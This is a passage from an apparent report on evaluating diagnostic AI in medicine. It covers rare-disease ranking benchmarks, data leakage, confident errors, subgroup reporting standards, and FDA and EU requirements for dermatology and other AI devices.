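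The choice of controls strongly affects predictive value. Ultromics (2025), which makes EchoGo, later announced a study that found 85% sensitivity and 93% specificity. At 2.2% prevalence, those figures would give a positive predictive value of 21% instead of 15.6%, almost entirely because specificity is three percentage points higher.

#### What happened to the flagged patients

Cleveland Clinic's *AI enhanced ECG analysis shows strong accuracy in detecting hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* describes a study in which an algorithm analysed ECGs from 45,873 patients and flagged 1,265 for possible hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. Of these, 511 already had a diagnosis, 63 were newly diagnosed on follow-up, and 691 turned out not to have the condition.

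45% of the alarms were correct, counting those for patients already diagnosed, but a doctor gains little from an alarm about a disease already on the patient's chart. Among the other 754 flagged patients, 8% had the disease, so the clinic investigated 11 people without it for each new diagnosis. The study also reports 100% sensitivity at its lowest threshold, but only "based on the study design". This figure reflects how the researchers counted cases and does not show that the algorithm found every patient with the disease.

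Mount Sinai's *Calibration of AI Algorithm Scores Can Help Identify High-Risk Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy Patients* recommends that hospitals convert scores into accurate probabilities and start follow-up with the patients most likely to be ill. This shortens the wait for those patients but does not find more cases.

### Ranking thousands of possible diseases

The usual measure for systems that rank possible diagnoses is recall at k, the share of patients whose correct diagnosis is among the first k suggestions. If a system puts the right disease first for 40 of 100 patients and in the first five for 60, its recall at 1 is 40% and its recall at 5 is 60%.

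Recall at k does not measure false alarms. A system that always lists five diseases gives each patient at least four wrong ones, even with perfect recall. Most tests also include only patients with a rare disease, so they cannot show what the system would suggest for the many more people whose puzzling symptoms have a common cause.

#### Deciding whether two names mean the same disease

Many rare diseases have several names, so testers match each answer to an entry in a catalogue such as Orphanet, which covers rare diseases, or OMIM, which covers human genes and genetic disorders. They must also decide whether to accept the name of a broader disease group as correct. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave credit for a disease group on one benchmark only if it contained fewer than ten diseases. For one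 enzyme deficiency, they accepted the name of its immediate family but not "metabolic disease with cataract".

How strictly a system's answers are judged usually changes its score by a few points. In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) tested a system called liteOdyssey on 370 published cases. Its first-ranked diagnosis was correct (recall at 1) in 58.6% of cases when a language model judged the answers and in 55.9% when the OMIM number had to match exactly.

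Testers create a more serious problem when they drop every patient whose diagnosis is missing from the catalogue, because those diseases are often the most recently discovered. Nguyen and colleagues instead kept 150 cases that they could not link to Orphanet and reported them separately. The underlying language model ranked the right disease first in 10.7% of these cases on its own, and in 60.7% as part of liteOdyssey, which gives it written diagnostic instructions and access to medical databases.

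#### DeepRare

*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, which uses a language model to direct more than 40 tools. DeepRare searches the medical literature and a bank of solved cases, proposes diseases, and then looks for evidence for or against each one. The researchers tested it on 6,563 cases from nine datasets. In the main comparison, the input was a list of terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for signs and symptoms.

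| Source of the cases | Cases | Recall at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matchmaker Exchange, from published papers | 40 | 78% |
| MyGene2, shared by families and researchers | 146 | 74% |
| Xinhua Hospital, Shanghai | 975 | 58% |
| MIMIC-IV, hospital notes from Boston | 1,875 | 29% |

DeepRare averaged 57.2% across the datasets, compared with 33.4% for the next best system. The average seems to weight every dataset equally, so the 40 published cases would count as much as the 1,875 from Boston. A hospital considering DeepRare would learn more from the results on datasets whose patients most resemble its own.

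DeepRare also did better than five physicians who each had at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. On 163 cases from Xinhua Hospital, it ranked the correct diagnosis first (recall at 1) 64.4% of the time, compared with an average of 54.6% for the physicians. It included the correct diagnosis in its top five (recall at 5) 78.5% of the time, compared with 65.6% for the physicians. The physicians could use search engines but not AI.

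The comparison differed from clinical practice because the physicians saw only the extracted terms and could not examine the patient or ask questions. They could also list fewer than five diseases if they felt confident, which may have lowered their recall at 5. The researchers started with 200 cases and removed 37 that physicians thought had too little information. If those cases had been kept and DeepRare had missed all of them, its recall at 1 would have been 52.5%. Removing them was fair to the physicians, but it left out patients with sparse records, who also need a diagnosis.

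Adding genetic data raised DeepRare's recall at 1 from 39.9% to 69.1% in 168 Xinhua patients with sequencing data. Exomiser, an established program for ranking genetic variants, scored 55.9%. Symptoms alone often cannot distinguish similar genetic diseases, and three specialists who reviewed 200 of DeepRare's failures attributed 38.5% of them to this. They attributed another 41% to weighting findings incorrectly, such as giving too much weight to a common antibody and too little to a very low enzyme level.

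#### MMRareBench

*MMRareBench* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 vision-language models on 1,756 questions with 7,958 images. The questions came from published case reports and covered 403 rare diseases. The models had to name the disease, plan treatment, connect findings across different types of image, and suggest further tests. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment | Connecting images | Further tests |
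|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 76.6 | 29.1 | 62.9 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 70.8 | 77.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.5 | 35.8 | 54.7 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.1 | 35.9 | 56.6 | 83.2 |
| Hulu-Med-14B (medical) | 52.0 | 14.2 | 6.1 | 38.8 |

Hulu-Med-14B was the best medical model at diagnosis but could hardly connect findings across images, a weakness that testing diagnosis alone would not have revealed.

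The treatment scores may be biased because GPT-5.1 wrote the reference answers and Qwen3-VL-235B graded the responses. The two highest scores went to GPT-5, which is closely related to GPT-5.1, and to Qwen3-VL-235B itself. Qwen3-VL-235B's lead over Claude was only 0.1 points, but GPT-5's lead was 13, and some of that lead may come from answering in a style similar to GPT-5.1's. Doctors could check this by grading a sample without knowing which model wrote each response.

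### Why the scores can be too high

#### The model may have seen the case before

Language models learn from public text, including case reports. Ning and colleagues removed titles, abstracts and conclusions from the case reports they used and masked the name of the disease, so that a model could not read the answer in the question. A model could still recognise a patient whose report was in its training data. The reports date from 2005 to 2025, so the models could have trained on many of them.

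A further risk is that a system searching during the test may find a report about the patient it is diagnosing. DeepRare's bank holds 67,795 solved cases. Zhao and colleagues removed those identical to a test case, but a second report of the same patient in different words could remain. According to Nguyen and colleagues, DeepRare's recall at 1 on the 370 published cases was 39.5% without the bank and between 51.6% and 56.0% with it. Most of that gain may be legitimate, since doctors also learn from similar patients, but the test cannot show how much came from finding reports of the same patients.

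The best way to avoid testing a system on cases it saw in training is to use unpublished hospital records. If testers have only published cases, they can choose reports that appeared after the model's training data ended and block the system from searching anything newer than that date. Records from another hospital can also expose memorisation. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) reports that extra training on solved cases improved results on similar cases but often worsened them on rare diseases from another hospital.

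#### Case reports are tidier than clinic notes

Case reports have the same weakness as the tidied-up written cases described earlier, because the author already knows the diagnosis and tends to include the details that point to it. This probably explains part of DeepRare's drop from 78% on published cases to 29% on the Boston notes.

Hospital records are not always harder to diagnose from than published cases. Chen and colleagues trained a language model, RaDaR, on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones, and measured how often the correct diagnosis was among its top five suggestions (recall at 5). On published cases, recall was 42.5% when the text stopped before any decisive test and 70.3% when it included those tests. On admission records, it ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% at three Chinese hospitals and was 48.1% at a Singapore children's hospital. Accuracy may depend more on how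 much of the investigation the text includes than on whether the case comes from a journal or a hospital.

Testers should cut off each record at a definite point, such as the end of the first visit. Chen and colleagues cut theirs off just before the diagnosis first appeared by name. By then a doctor may already suspect the disease and have ordered tests for it, which gives the system a strong hint.

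Testers should also give the system the original notes. When Chen and colleagues reduced the notes to standard symptom terms, RaDaR's recall at 5 fell from 66.9% to 35.1% at one hospital and from 72.6% to 28.6% at another.

#### Solved cases are easier than unsolved ones

Testers need to know the correct diagnosis to score a system's answer, so they use patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for patients who remain undiagnosed after ordinary investigations, supplies harder cases. Nguyen and colleagues tested liteOdyssey on 515 patients whom the network had eventually diagnosed.

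| Cases | Language model alone | liteOdyssey |
|---|---|---|
| 1,243 public benchmark cases | 26.5% | 59.3% |
| 515 network patients | 16.7% | 20.4% |

The benefit shrank from 33 percentage points to less than 4. The drop has several possible causes. The network's patients often had atypical symptoms in several organs, the two tests used different versions of GPT-5, and searches that found a patient's own published report could have inflated the result in the first row. Whatever the cause, a hospital with patients like these would see a much smaller benefit than the one measured on the benchmark.

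Even these 515 patients eventually received a diagnosis. For people who remain undiagnosed, testers cannot calculate recall and can only count how many new diagnoses the system leads to.

#### An average can hide most of the diseases

DeepRare's test covered 2,919 diseases, with an average of just over two cases each. Zhao and colleagues report that recall at 1 was above 80% for 31.8% of the diseases with ten or fewer cases. This figure is weak evidence of how reliably the system would recognise the next patient with any one of these diseases, because a disease with one case can only score 0% or 100%, and any disease with five or fewer cases needs a perfect result to pass 80%.

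Broader groups of diseases can show weaknesses more clearly. DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 66% of cases for kidney and urinary diseases and 31% for lung diseases. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* describes PhenoBrain, an older system that ranked the right disease first in 49% of cases, compared with 41% for 50 physicians. In cardiology, the figures were 20% for PhenoBrain and 53% for the physicians. The cardiology result is probably based on about 15 cases, but it is a good reason for a heart clinic to run its own test.

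Testers should publish the number of cases for each disease and list the diseases the system never found. They can average the results over diseases as well as over patients, so that a few diseases with many cases do not dominate.

### Confirming a diagnosis with only a handful of patients

If a country has three known patients with a disease, a system that identifies all three has a lower confidence limit of only 44% for sensitivity. With so few patients, testers learn more by checking each diagnosis thoroughly than by calculating a percentage.

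A genetic test is the usual way to check a diagnosis of an inherited disease. In a study described in OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), at least two researchers reviewed each of the model's suggestions. A suggestion counted as a diagnosis only if experts classified the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified laboratory confirmed it, and the clinical team gave the result to the family. The model also proposed a new genetic cause for one patient's vitiligo, a loss of skin pigment, but the researchers treated that as a hypothesis to test in the laboratory.

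A system's suggestion can be right even when a genetic test is negative. One of RaDaR's test patients had a 16-year history of fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body, and earlier blood tests had found no genetic cause. At the first visit, RaDaR suggested a disorder in which only some of the body's cells carry the mutation. Doctors considered it at the fourth visit, and a test of the affected tissue later supported it. Testers who relied on the blood tests would have marked RaDaR's suggestion as an error.

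When a disease has no definitive test, the experts who judge suggested diagnoses should not know which ones came from the AI. In the liteOdyssey study, two physicians scored the lists of suggestions for 120 network patients without knowing which system had produced them. They disagreed on 66 lists, which a third physician settled, but most of the disagreements must have been small because overall agreement was high. Experts can still share a mistaken belief, so testers should also follow patients to see whether the disease develops as expected and whether treatment works.

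### Counting new diagnoses and false leads

Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI gave the o3 Deep Research model clinical and genetic data from 376 cases that specialists had failed to solve. The work led to 18 confirmed diagnoses (4.8%, 95% interval 3.0% to 7.4%). The same method had earlier found the right gene and variant twice in a row in 48 of 51 cases with known answers (94%).

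The two percentages measure different things, because many of the unsolved patients may have no single-gene disease or may have a variant that was not in the data. But 4.8% is a much better guide to what a clinic can expect from reanalysing its unsolved cases. Seven of the 18 diagnoses had already been made by someone else but were missing from the record the researchers used. The other 11 patients, or 2.9%, received a new diagnosis.

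Some of the 11 cases might have been solved without the model. Researchers keep linking new genes to disease, so specialists who reopen old cases without AI also solve some of them. Only a comparison group could show how many more cases the model helps solve.

Diagnostic yield also depends heavily on which patients enter the study. JMIR describes ThinkRare, an algorithm at a Canadian children's hospital that searches records for patients who have not been referred to a genetics clinic. It has led to 21 new diagnoses, with a "70% success rate so far". If that rate refers to patients who had sequencing, about 30 were sequenced. These patients had not previously had a full genetic investigation, so the figure does not show that ThinkRare is better than o3.

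The o3 study did not measure time, cost or the number of false leads. If two experts had spent an hour each on every case, the study would have taken about 42 hours of expert work per diagnosis. That might be a good use of their time, but a hospital cannot plan for it without measured figures. False leads can also bring further tests for the patient and needless worry for relatives who might share the gene.

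#### Confident mistakes

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to diagnose five difficult written cases using either internet search alone or search plus the AI system RaDaR. Among the 76 who finished, average accuracy was 28.0% with search alone and 49.4% with RaDaR added. But an AI suggestion can also make doctors too sure of a wrong answer.

Physicians with RaDaR, however, reported high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong answers, compared with 27.1% for those without it. Multiplying these percentages by the error rates gives about 33 confident mistakes per 100 cases with RaDaR and about 20 without it. RaDaR reduced mistakes overall but increased confident mistakes, which doctors would be least likely to recheck.

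#### A prospective study

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much sooner RaDaR might have helped 113 patients whose diagnosis had taken several visits. They gave it the notes available at each visit and let it list up to ten diseases. In 61% of cases, the list included the right disease before doctors first suspected it. The average gain across all patients was 1.9 months. The patients had waited an average of 46 months since their first symptoms, but 40 of those months passed before they reached the hospitals in the study, so earlier diagnosis there could not remove most of the delay.

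Such retrospective studies also assume that a doctor would have picked the right disease from the system's ten suggestions and ordered the right test. A prospective study would enrol every patient referred with an unexplained illness, including those who turn out to have a common disease. It would record the system's suggestions at the first visit and randomly choose which doctors see them. After a fixed period, perhaps two years, investigators would compare the two groups of doctors on the number of confirmed diagnoses, the time they took, and the tests and expert hours spent on suggestions that proved wrong. They should keep following the patients who still have no diagnosis, since a suggestion that seems wrong today may prove correct when someone discovers the gene responsible.

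## Reporting results by subgroup

Doctors and hospitals usually see a journal article or a manufacturer's summary of a test rather than the data. If it gives only averages, they cannot tell how well the software works for the unusual patients they treat. A useful report gives enough detail for them to check the results for each group themselves.

### What a useful report contains

Suppose the manufacturer of the invented pneumothorax software tests it on 1,500 adults, 300 of whom have a pneumothorax on CT. Before the test, the manufacturer sets the threshold at 0.30 and plans to compare patients by size of pneumothorax, position during the X-ray, and sex. After seeing the results, it also looks at patients with bullae, air pockets that can resemble a pneumothorax.

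| Group | Found / with pneumothorax | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Unflagged / without it | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 270 / 300 | 90% (86–93) | 1,080 / 1,200 | 90% (88–92) |
| Large pneumothorax | 174 / 180 | 97% (93–98) | n/a | n/a |
| Small pneumothorax | 96 / 120 | 80% (72–86) | n/a | n/a |
| Upright | 220 / 240 | 92% (87–95) | 874 / 960 | 91% (89–93) |
| Lying down | 50 / 60 | 83% (72–91) | 206 / 240 | 86% (81–90) |
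| Women | 92 / 100 | 92% (85–96) | 507 / 560 | 91% (88–93) |
| Men | 165 / 180 | 92% (87–95) | 540 / 600 | 90% (87–92) |
| Sex not recorded | 13 / 20 | 65% (43–82) | 33 / 40 | 83% (68–91) |
| Bullae (unplanned) | 8 / 8 | 100% (68–100) | 10 / 25 | 40% (23–59) |
| Under 18 | Not tested | | Not tested | |

Each row gives separate counts of people with and without the disease, so that readers can check the intervals for both sensitivity and specificity. The rows for size have no specificity because people without a pneumothorax cannot be grouped by its size. A note should give the threshold, how the manufacturer chose it, and how many patients with a pneumothorax, and how many without one, got no result from the software.

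### How to read the table

The clearest result is that the AI missed small pneumothoraces more often than large ones. Small ones make up 40% of the cases but 80% of the misses. The manufacturer planned this comparison, and the confidence intervals for the two groups are far apart.

The software's sensitivity is about 8 percentage points lower for patients lying down than for upright patients, with an interval from 18 points lower to 2 points higher. The two groups' own intervals overlap, but that does not show that the software works equally well for both. The table also cannot show whether position causes the difference, because patients lying down may have had more small pneumothoraces. A table dividing patients by both pneumothorax size and position would help.

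Sensitivity seems to be the same for women and men, but this depends on the 20 patients whose sex nobody recorded. If all 20 were women, sensitivity for women would be 87.5%. These patients also had worse results than the rest. They may have arrived unconscious or badly injured, so leaving them out of the table would hide a group that deserves attention.

The sensitivity of 100% in patients with bullae is based on only eight cases, so it offers little reassurance. The specificity of 40% is more important. The manufacturer chose this group after seeing the results, so the true specificity may be somewhat higher, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain so large a drop from 90%. The manufacturer should check the specificity on new patients and warn users in the meantime. The table provides no evidence about children.

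*Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography* (2026) reports no significant difference between dense and non-dense breasts, with AUCs of 0.99 and 0.96. The whole study included only 15 breasts with cancer, so it could easily have missed an important difference.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) lists eight cancers that the AI missed, of which 75% were invasive ductal carcinomas and 25% invasive lobular carcinomas. Ductal cancers were also much more common in the sample. The AI missed 6 of 70 ductal cancers (9%) and 2 of 15 lobular ones (13%). The intervals for sensitivity, 83–96% for ductal and 62–96% for lobular, are too wide to show which type it finds more reliably. Readers can calculate these miss rates only because the table gives the number of cancers of each type as well as the percentages.

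### How often anyone reports this

Walston and colleagues found 545 published studies of commercial radiology AI, covering 252 products. Of those studies, 392 described the patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 (14% of the 545) gave both the number of patients and the AI's performance for each group. Even some of those 77 may not be useful, because a study could be counted without reporting how many patients in each group had the disease.

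Other surveys covered what regulators and manufacturers publish. Lin and colleagues checked FDA summaries for 691 devices and found results for at least one subgroup in 60 (9%). *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices, 505 of which had a reported clinical study. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) covered the package inserts of all 20 radiology AI products approved in Japan by the end of 2024.

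| Survey | Documents | By sex | By age | By race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walston and colleagues | 545 published studies | 59 | 40 | 8 |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 FDA summaries | 49 | 37 | 17 |
| Windecker and colleagues* | 505 devices with a clinical study | 145 | 117 | Not counted |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 20 Japanese package inserts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Counts any information on subgroups, which may include the number of patients without the AI's performance.

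Evidence is mixed on whether subgroup reporting is improving. Subgroup results appeared in 2.5% of FDA summaries for devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of summaries for later devices. In published studies, Walston and colleagues found no clear trend. The odds that a study reported subgroup results rose by an estimated 4% a year, with an interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Over ten years, that interval runs from a drop of a third to a tripling of the odds, so their survey does not rule out a real improvement.

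Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, reviewed 27 studies and concluded that several showed worse performance for Black and Hispanic patients. Not all of the 27 studies tested AI by race. One is on waiting times in children's emergency departments, and another is on how often men receive a prostate MRI. The review's criteria also list narrative reviews as both eligible and excluded. The review is therefore weak evidence of how often AI performs worse for these patients, or by how much.

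Researchers who study fairness report more, but still leave gaps. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* covers 87 publications on the subject. Of these, 83% reported subgroup sizes, 44% reported a measure of uncertainty, and 36% reported the threshold and how the researchers chose it. Some of the 87 were reviews, which had less reason to give these details, so the shares for original studies may be higher.

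#### Disease subtypes and rare findings

None of the four surveys in the table counted how many studies reported results by disease subtype or for rare findings. Narrower surveys suggest that such results are scarce too. *Enhancing the fairness of AI prediction models by Quasi-Pareto improvement* cites 48 papers on AI that distinguishes benign from malignant thyroid nodules. Only four discussed results for the less common cancers, such as medullary carcinoma (1–3% of thyroid cancers) and anaplastic carcinoma (under 1%). The other 44 gave results only for all patients together or for the most common type. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), 7 of 26 studies gave results by breast density, although mammography performs worst in dense breasts.

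Manufacturers may have more evidence than they publish. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023), the subgroup analyses manufacturers send to the FDA can cover disease subtype and the size or shape of a lesion. Doctors can use those results only if they appear in the public summary or the labelling.

### What the guidelines ask for

#### STARD and STARD-AI

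*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) is a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy. Several items are directly relevant to subgroups. Researchers should give the threshold and the reason for it, explain how they handled missing data, and publish a table of test results against true diagnoses. They should also report how severe the disease was in patients with it and which other conditions the remaining patients had. These last two items can reveal that a test set was made up of advanced cases and healthy volunteers.

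Under the checklist, authors should report any analyses of how accuracy varied between subgroups and separate planned analyses from exploratory ones. Authors who did no such analysis can satisfy this item without giving any subgroup results. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends the checklist to AI, with added attention to datasets, algorithmic bias and fairness.

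A checklist helps only if authors follow it. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 accuracy studies published in one radiology journal in 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% included the table of test results against true diagnoses, which readers need to recalculate sensitivity. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026) found that none of 91 studies fully met two similar guidelines, CLAIM and TRIPOD-AI. Full compliance is a strict standard, but the missing details included how the researchers developed and calibrated their models.

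#### STANDING Together

The STANDING Together recommendations are more specific about subgroups. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to them (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*). Eighteen of the 29 recommendations are for people who compile datasets, and 11 are for people who use them to build or test AI.

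People who compile a dataset should list the groups in it and explain why any expected group is missing. They should also give the share of people recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and report whether missing data are more common in some groups.

Testers should choose in advance the groups that may be at risk, then compare each group's results with those of the other groups and with the overall result, including a measure of uncertainty. They should say when they have no data for a group. They should also look for problems in groups they did not choose in advance, and disclose any thresholds that differ between groups.

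Most of the examples in the recommendations concern social and demographic traits, such as age, ethnicity and disability. However, the definition of a relevant trait includes diagnoses and blood test results, so testers can also apply the recommendations to a rare subtype of a disease. Testers have to choose the subtypes themselves, because the recommendations do not list any.

#### Model cards

A model card is a short document that developers publish with an AI model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 for AI in general. Each card covers the model's intended use, training and test data, limitations, and performance for different groups and combinations of groups. For clinical AI, the relevant groups could include disease subtypes and scanner types as well as demographic groups.

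Walston and colleagues support a similar "facts label" that would present subgroup results in a standard format. The format makes results easier to find, but percentages alone don't show how many cases they are based on or how precise they are. The label should also include the counts and intervals, and a row for each important group that nobody tested.

### Objections to publishing the details

Small subgroups can produce alarming results by chance, and a hospital might reject good software because it missed the condition in two of five patients. Reporting confidence intervals and clearly labeling unplanned analyses reduce this risk. Withholding the results prevents other researchers from pooling them with those of similar studies. Pooling gives a fair answer only if all the studies publish their counts, even when their results are unremarkable.

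Reporting results by race and ethnicity can reveal gaps in performance, though some object that the categories are crude. Definitions differ between countries, and a single category can include people with very different ancestry and living conditions. But AI can infer race from medical images without being told it, so software can still perform differently by race when a report leaves race out. Alderman and colleagues recommend that people describe their own race and ethnicity where possible, and that dataset compilers disclose when someone else assigned or merged the categories. If results differ between groups, testers can look for a more direct cause, such as the scanner, the severity of the disease or how late patients reached the hospital.

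Privacy is a stronger objection, especially for rare diseases. A table that shows one woman in her eighties with a rare tumour at a named hospital may identify her to people who know her. Alderman and colleagues point out that revealing a person's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution in some countries. They recommend publishing totals for groups when individual records would put people at risk.

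Hiding the smallest numbers in a table does not always protect patients' privacy, because readers can sometimes calculate them from the other figures. If a table omits the number of women with a tumour but shows 14 patients in total and 13 men, readers can tell that there was one woman. Testers can often protect patients by combining hospitals or age bands while keeping the disease subtypes separate. If the table could still identify someone, they can give the full version to the regulator and state publicly that the group was too small to report safely.

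Manufacturers may also fear that competitors will use the figures against them. A company that publishes a sensitivity of 80% for small pneumothoraces could lose sales to one that publishes only an average of 90%, even if the second product is worse. A product tested on harder cases will also look less accurate than it would on easier ones. Both problems are good reasons for every manufacturer to report the same groups in the same format, and to test on a shared set of cases where possible. Companies can do this without releasing their data, since most readers need only a summary of the patients and results.

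Commercial secrecy is probably not the main reason for the gaps in published research. Walston and colleagues found no significant link between subgroup reporting and either funding from the manufacturer or authors' ties to it. Independent researchers could therefore reduce these gaps by publishing the counts they already have, without waiting for companies to change.

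## Meeting regulators' requirements before release

A regulator can refuse to let a device go on sale without subgroup results, which researchers can leave out of a journal article. In March 2026, the FDA required these results for certain devices that help dermatologists judge suspicious skin lesions. Its order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices*, also set a minimum sensitivity for the most dangerous lesions and took effect on 24 April.

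### The FDA's rules for dermatologists' devices

The order moved devices that examine a lesion with light, such as MelaFind, and devices that measure how a lesion conducts electricity, such as Nevisense, from class III, the highest-risk class, to class II. They now need only 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval. The FDA expects the change to shorten its reviews and encourage more manufacturers to develop these devices. The order does not cover DermaSensor, which is for doctors other than dermatologists and has its own class II category.

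Manufacturers that take the easier route must meet special controls, which are binding requirements that the FDA writes for a specific type of device. These controls are the most relevant to unusual cases.

| Subject | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Dangerous lesions | Show that the device has a sensitivity of at least 90% for lesions with high metastatic potential (those likely to spread to other organs), or give a clinical justification for a lower figure |
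| Specificity | Give a clinical justification for the figure, whatever it is |
| Benefit to doctors | Show that doctors are more accurate with the device than without it |
| Subgroups | Test a representative range of patients and analyse results by age, body site, skin type and other relevant factors |
| Look-alikes | Justify the number and range of harmless lesions that resemble each cancer |
| Reference standard | Justify how the study settled each diagnosis |
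| Labelling | Give sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, report results for all clinically relevant subgroups, describe the patients in the training data, and name any groups for whom the device may work less well or lacks validation |

Dermatologists or other representatives of the intended users must also choose the test lesions. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to test only on easy cases.

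### What the 90% minimum guarantees

The minimum applies to all the dangerous lesions together, and the order sets none for any subgroup. Suppose a device finds 282 of 300 melanomas, or 94% (interval 91% to 96%), but only 7 of the 12 in skin types IV to VI. Its measured sensitivity in darker skin is 58% (interval 32% to 81%), so its true sensitivity for these patients is almost certainly below 90%. The device would still meet the minimum, although the manufacturer would have to publish the subgroup result and the FDA could object to it.

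The order also doesn't specify whether the 90% is the measured sensitivity or the lower limit of its confidence interval. One commenter asked the FDA to require a lower limit above 90%, but the agency left this out of the final text. A device that found 27 of 30 melanomas would have a measured sensitivity of 90%, but its interval would run from 74% to 97%. Even a device that missed none would have to be tested on at least 35 melanomas for the lower limit to reach 90%. The sample sizes from Shrestha and Dahal given earlier suggest that a manufacturer expecting a sensitivity of 95% should plan for 387 melanomas.

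Uncommon forms of a disease get less attention than uncommon patients. The FDA's advisory panel wanted manufacturers to evaluate subtypes of lesion, and the FDA agreed, but the binding text lists only age, body site and skin type, followed by "other clinical factors as applicable". A manufacturer might therefore report a single figure for all melanomas, including amelanotic melanomas, which have little or no dark pigment and are easy to mistake for something harmless. If these made up 5% of the melanomas in the test, a device could miss all of them and still have an overall sensitivity of 94%.

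The comparison between doctors with and without the device has a similar weakness, because the FDA did not specify how to measure accuracy. In a hypothetical study of 1,000 lesions, 50 are melanomas. Without the device, doctors find 45 melanomas and correctly dismiss 475 harmless lesions, so they are right about 52% of the lesions. With the device, they find 43 melanomas and correctly dismiss 570 harmless lesions, so they are right about 61%. Their accuracy improves, but they miss two more melanomas. FDA reviewers would probably notice this, but a manufacturer could avoid the problem by choosing a measure that gives missed melanomas more weight.

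Manufacturers don't need all the evidence before release. They may combine earlier tests with a follow-up study, which the FDA requires unless it decides that the earlier data are sufficient. These studies generally have up to three years to enrol participants, and the agency expects them to supply some of the missing evidence on groups with few cases. Until they do, patients in those groups depend on doctors reading the labelling and heeding its warnings.

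### The dispute over the evidence

The FDA proposed the change in June 2022 and put it to its advisory panel the following month. According to the Federal Register, most members thought there was too little information to write special controls. They wanted to know more about how the devices perform in everyday use, and several worried about the harm from false negatives. Some members thought the devices should stay in class III.

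The FDA also received more than 50 sets of comments. Supporters argued that the change would improve access to skin care, and one said that similar devices had been widely used in Europe for years without any meaningful harm that they knew of. Opponents argued that the devices differ too much to be covered by one set of tests, or that the consequences of a wrong diagnosis are too serious for the lighter route.

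The FDA replied that it already had enough information from MelaFind's approval, published research, and its own databases of recalls and adverse events. It pointed out that the law allows it to base special controls on a single device and does not require it to have data from everyday use first. It also stressed that dermatologists use these devices as one source of information about a lesion that already looks suspicious.

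The panel meeting led the FDA to add the 90% minimum, the follow-up studies, and the requirement that clinical tests cover age, body site and skin type. The FDA also strengthened the labelling rules.

The FDA is right that it can decide what manufacturers must prove without knowing how well every future device will work, but its case is weaker for unusual patients. Only nine of the 1,631 lesions in MelaFind's study were in skin types V and VI. Adverse event reports are unlikely to fill that gap because they omit misses that nobody noticed. The FDA could not tell from this evidence what sensitivity is achievable in darker skin or how many cases to demand. The order leaves the required sensitivity and number of cases to be decided in each device's review.

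Some commenters also worried about manufacturers changing their algorithms. The FDA said that expanding the training data or moving the threshold would probably require a new clearance, unless the manufacturer has a predetermined change control plan, under which the agency agrees to specified changes in advance. Such a plan should include separate checks on rare cases, since missing more of them would hardly change average performance.

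### The FDA's draft guidance for all AI devices

The March order covers a narrow group of products. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers many more, applying to AI devices that take the 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval route. The agency issued it as a draft in January 2025, and even a final version would not bind manufacturers, who could use another approach that satisfies the law. In FDA guidance, "should" means that something is recommended but not required.

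The draft recommends that manufacturers use test data that represent the intended patients, analyse results for subgroups, and report confidence intervals. It also covers what information the labelling should give users about the data and the device's performance and limitations. One stated aim is to find out whether a device benefits "all relevant demographic groups" similarly, such as those defined by race, ethnicity, sex and age. One appendix gives an example of a model card, and another shows how to include one in the public summary of a 510(k) clearance.

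The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed it on the B-list, for documents the agency would finish if resources allowed. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The FDA also plans to draft advice on generative AI. In August, it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) asking for views on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards.

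### What European law requires

#### The medical device regulation

Europe's main law on medical devices, Regulation 2017/745, requires a manufacturer to state which patients a device is for and to support that use with clinical evidence. The manufacturer decides how much evidence is enough and must justify that decision. For most diagnostic software, a notified body then checks the decision. The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity for diagnostic AI and has no list of subgroups like the one in the FDA's order.

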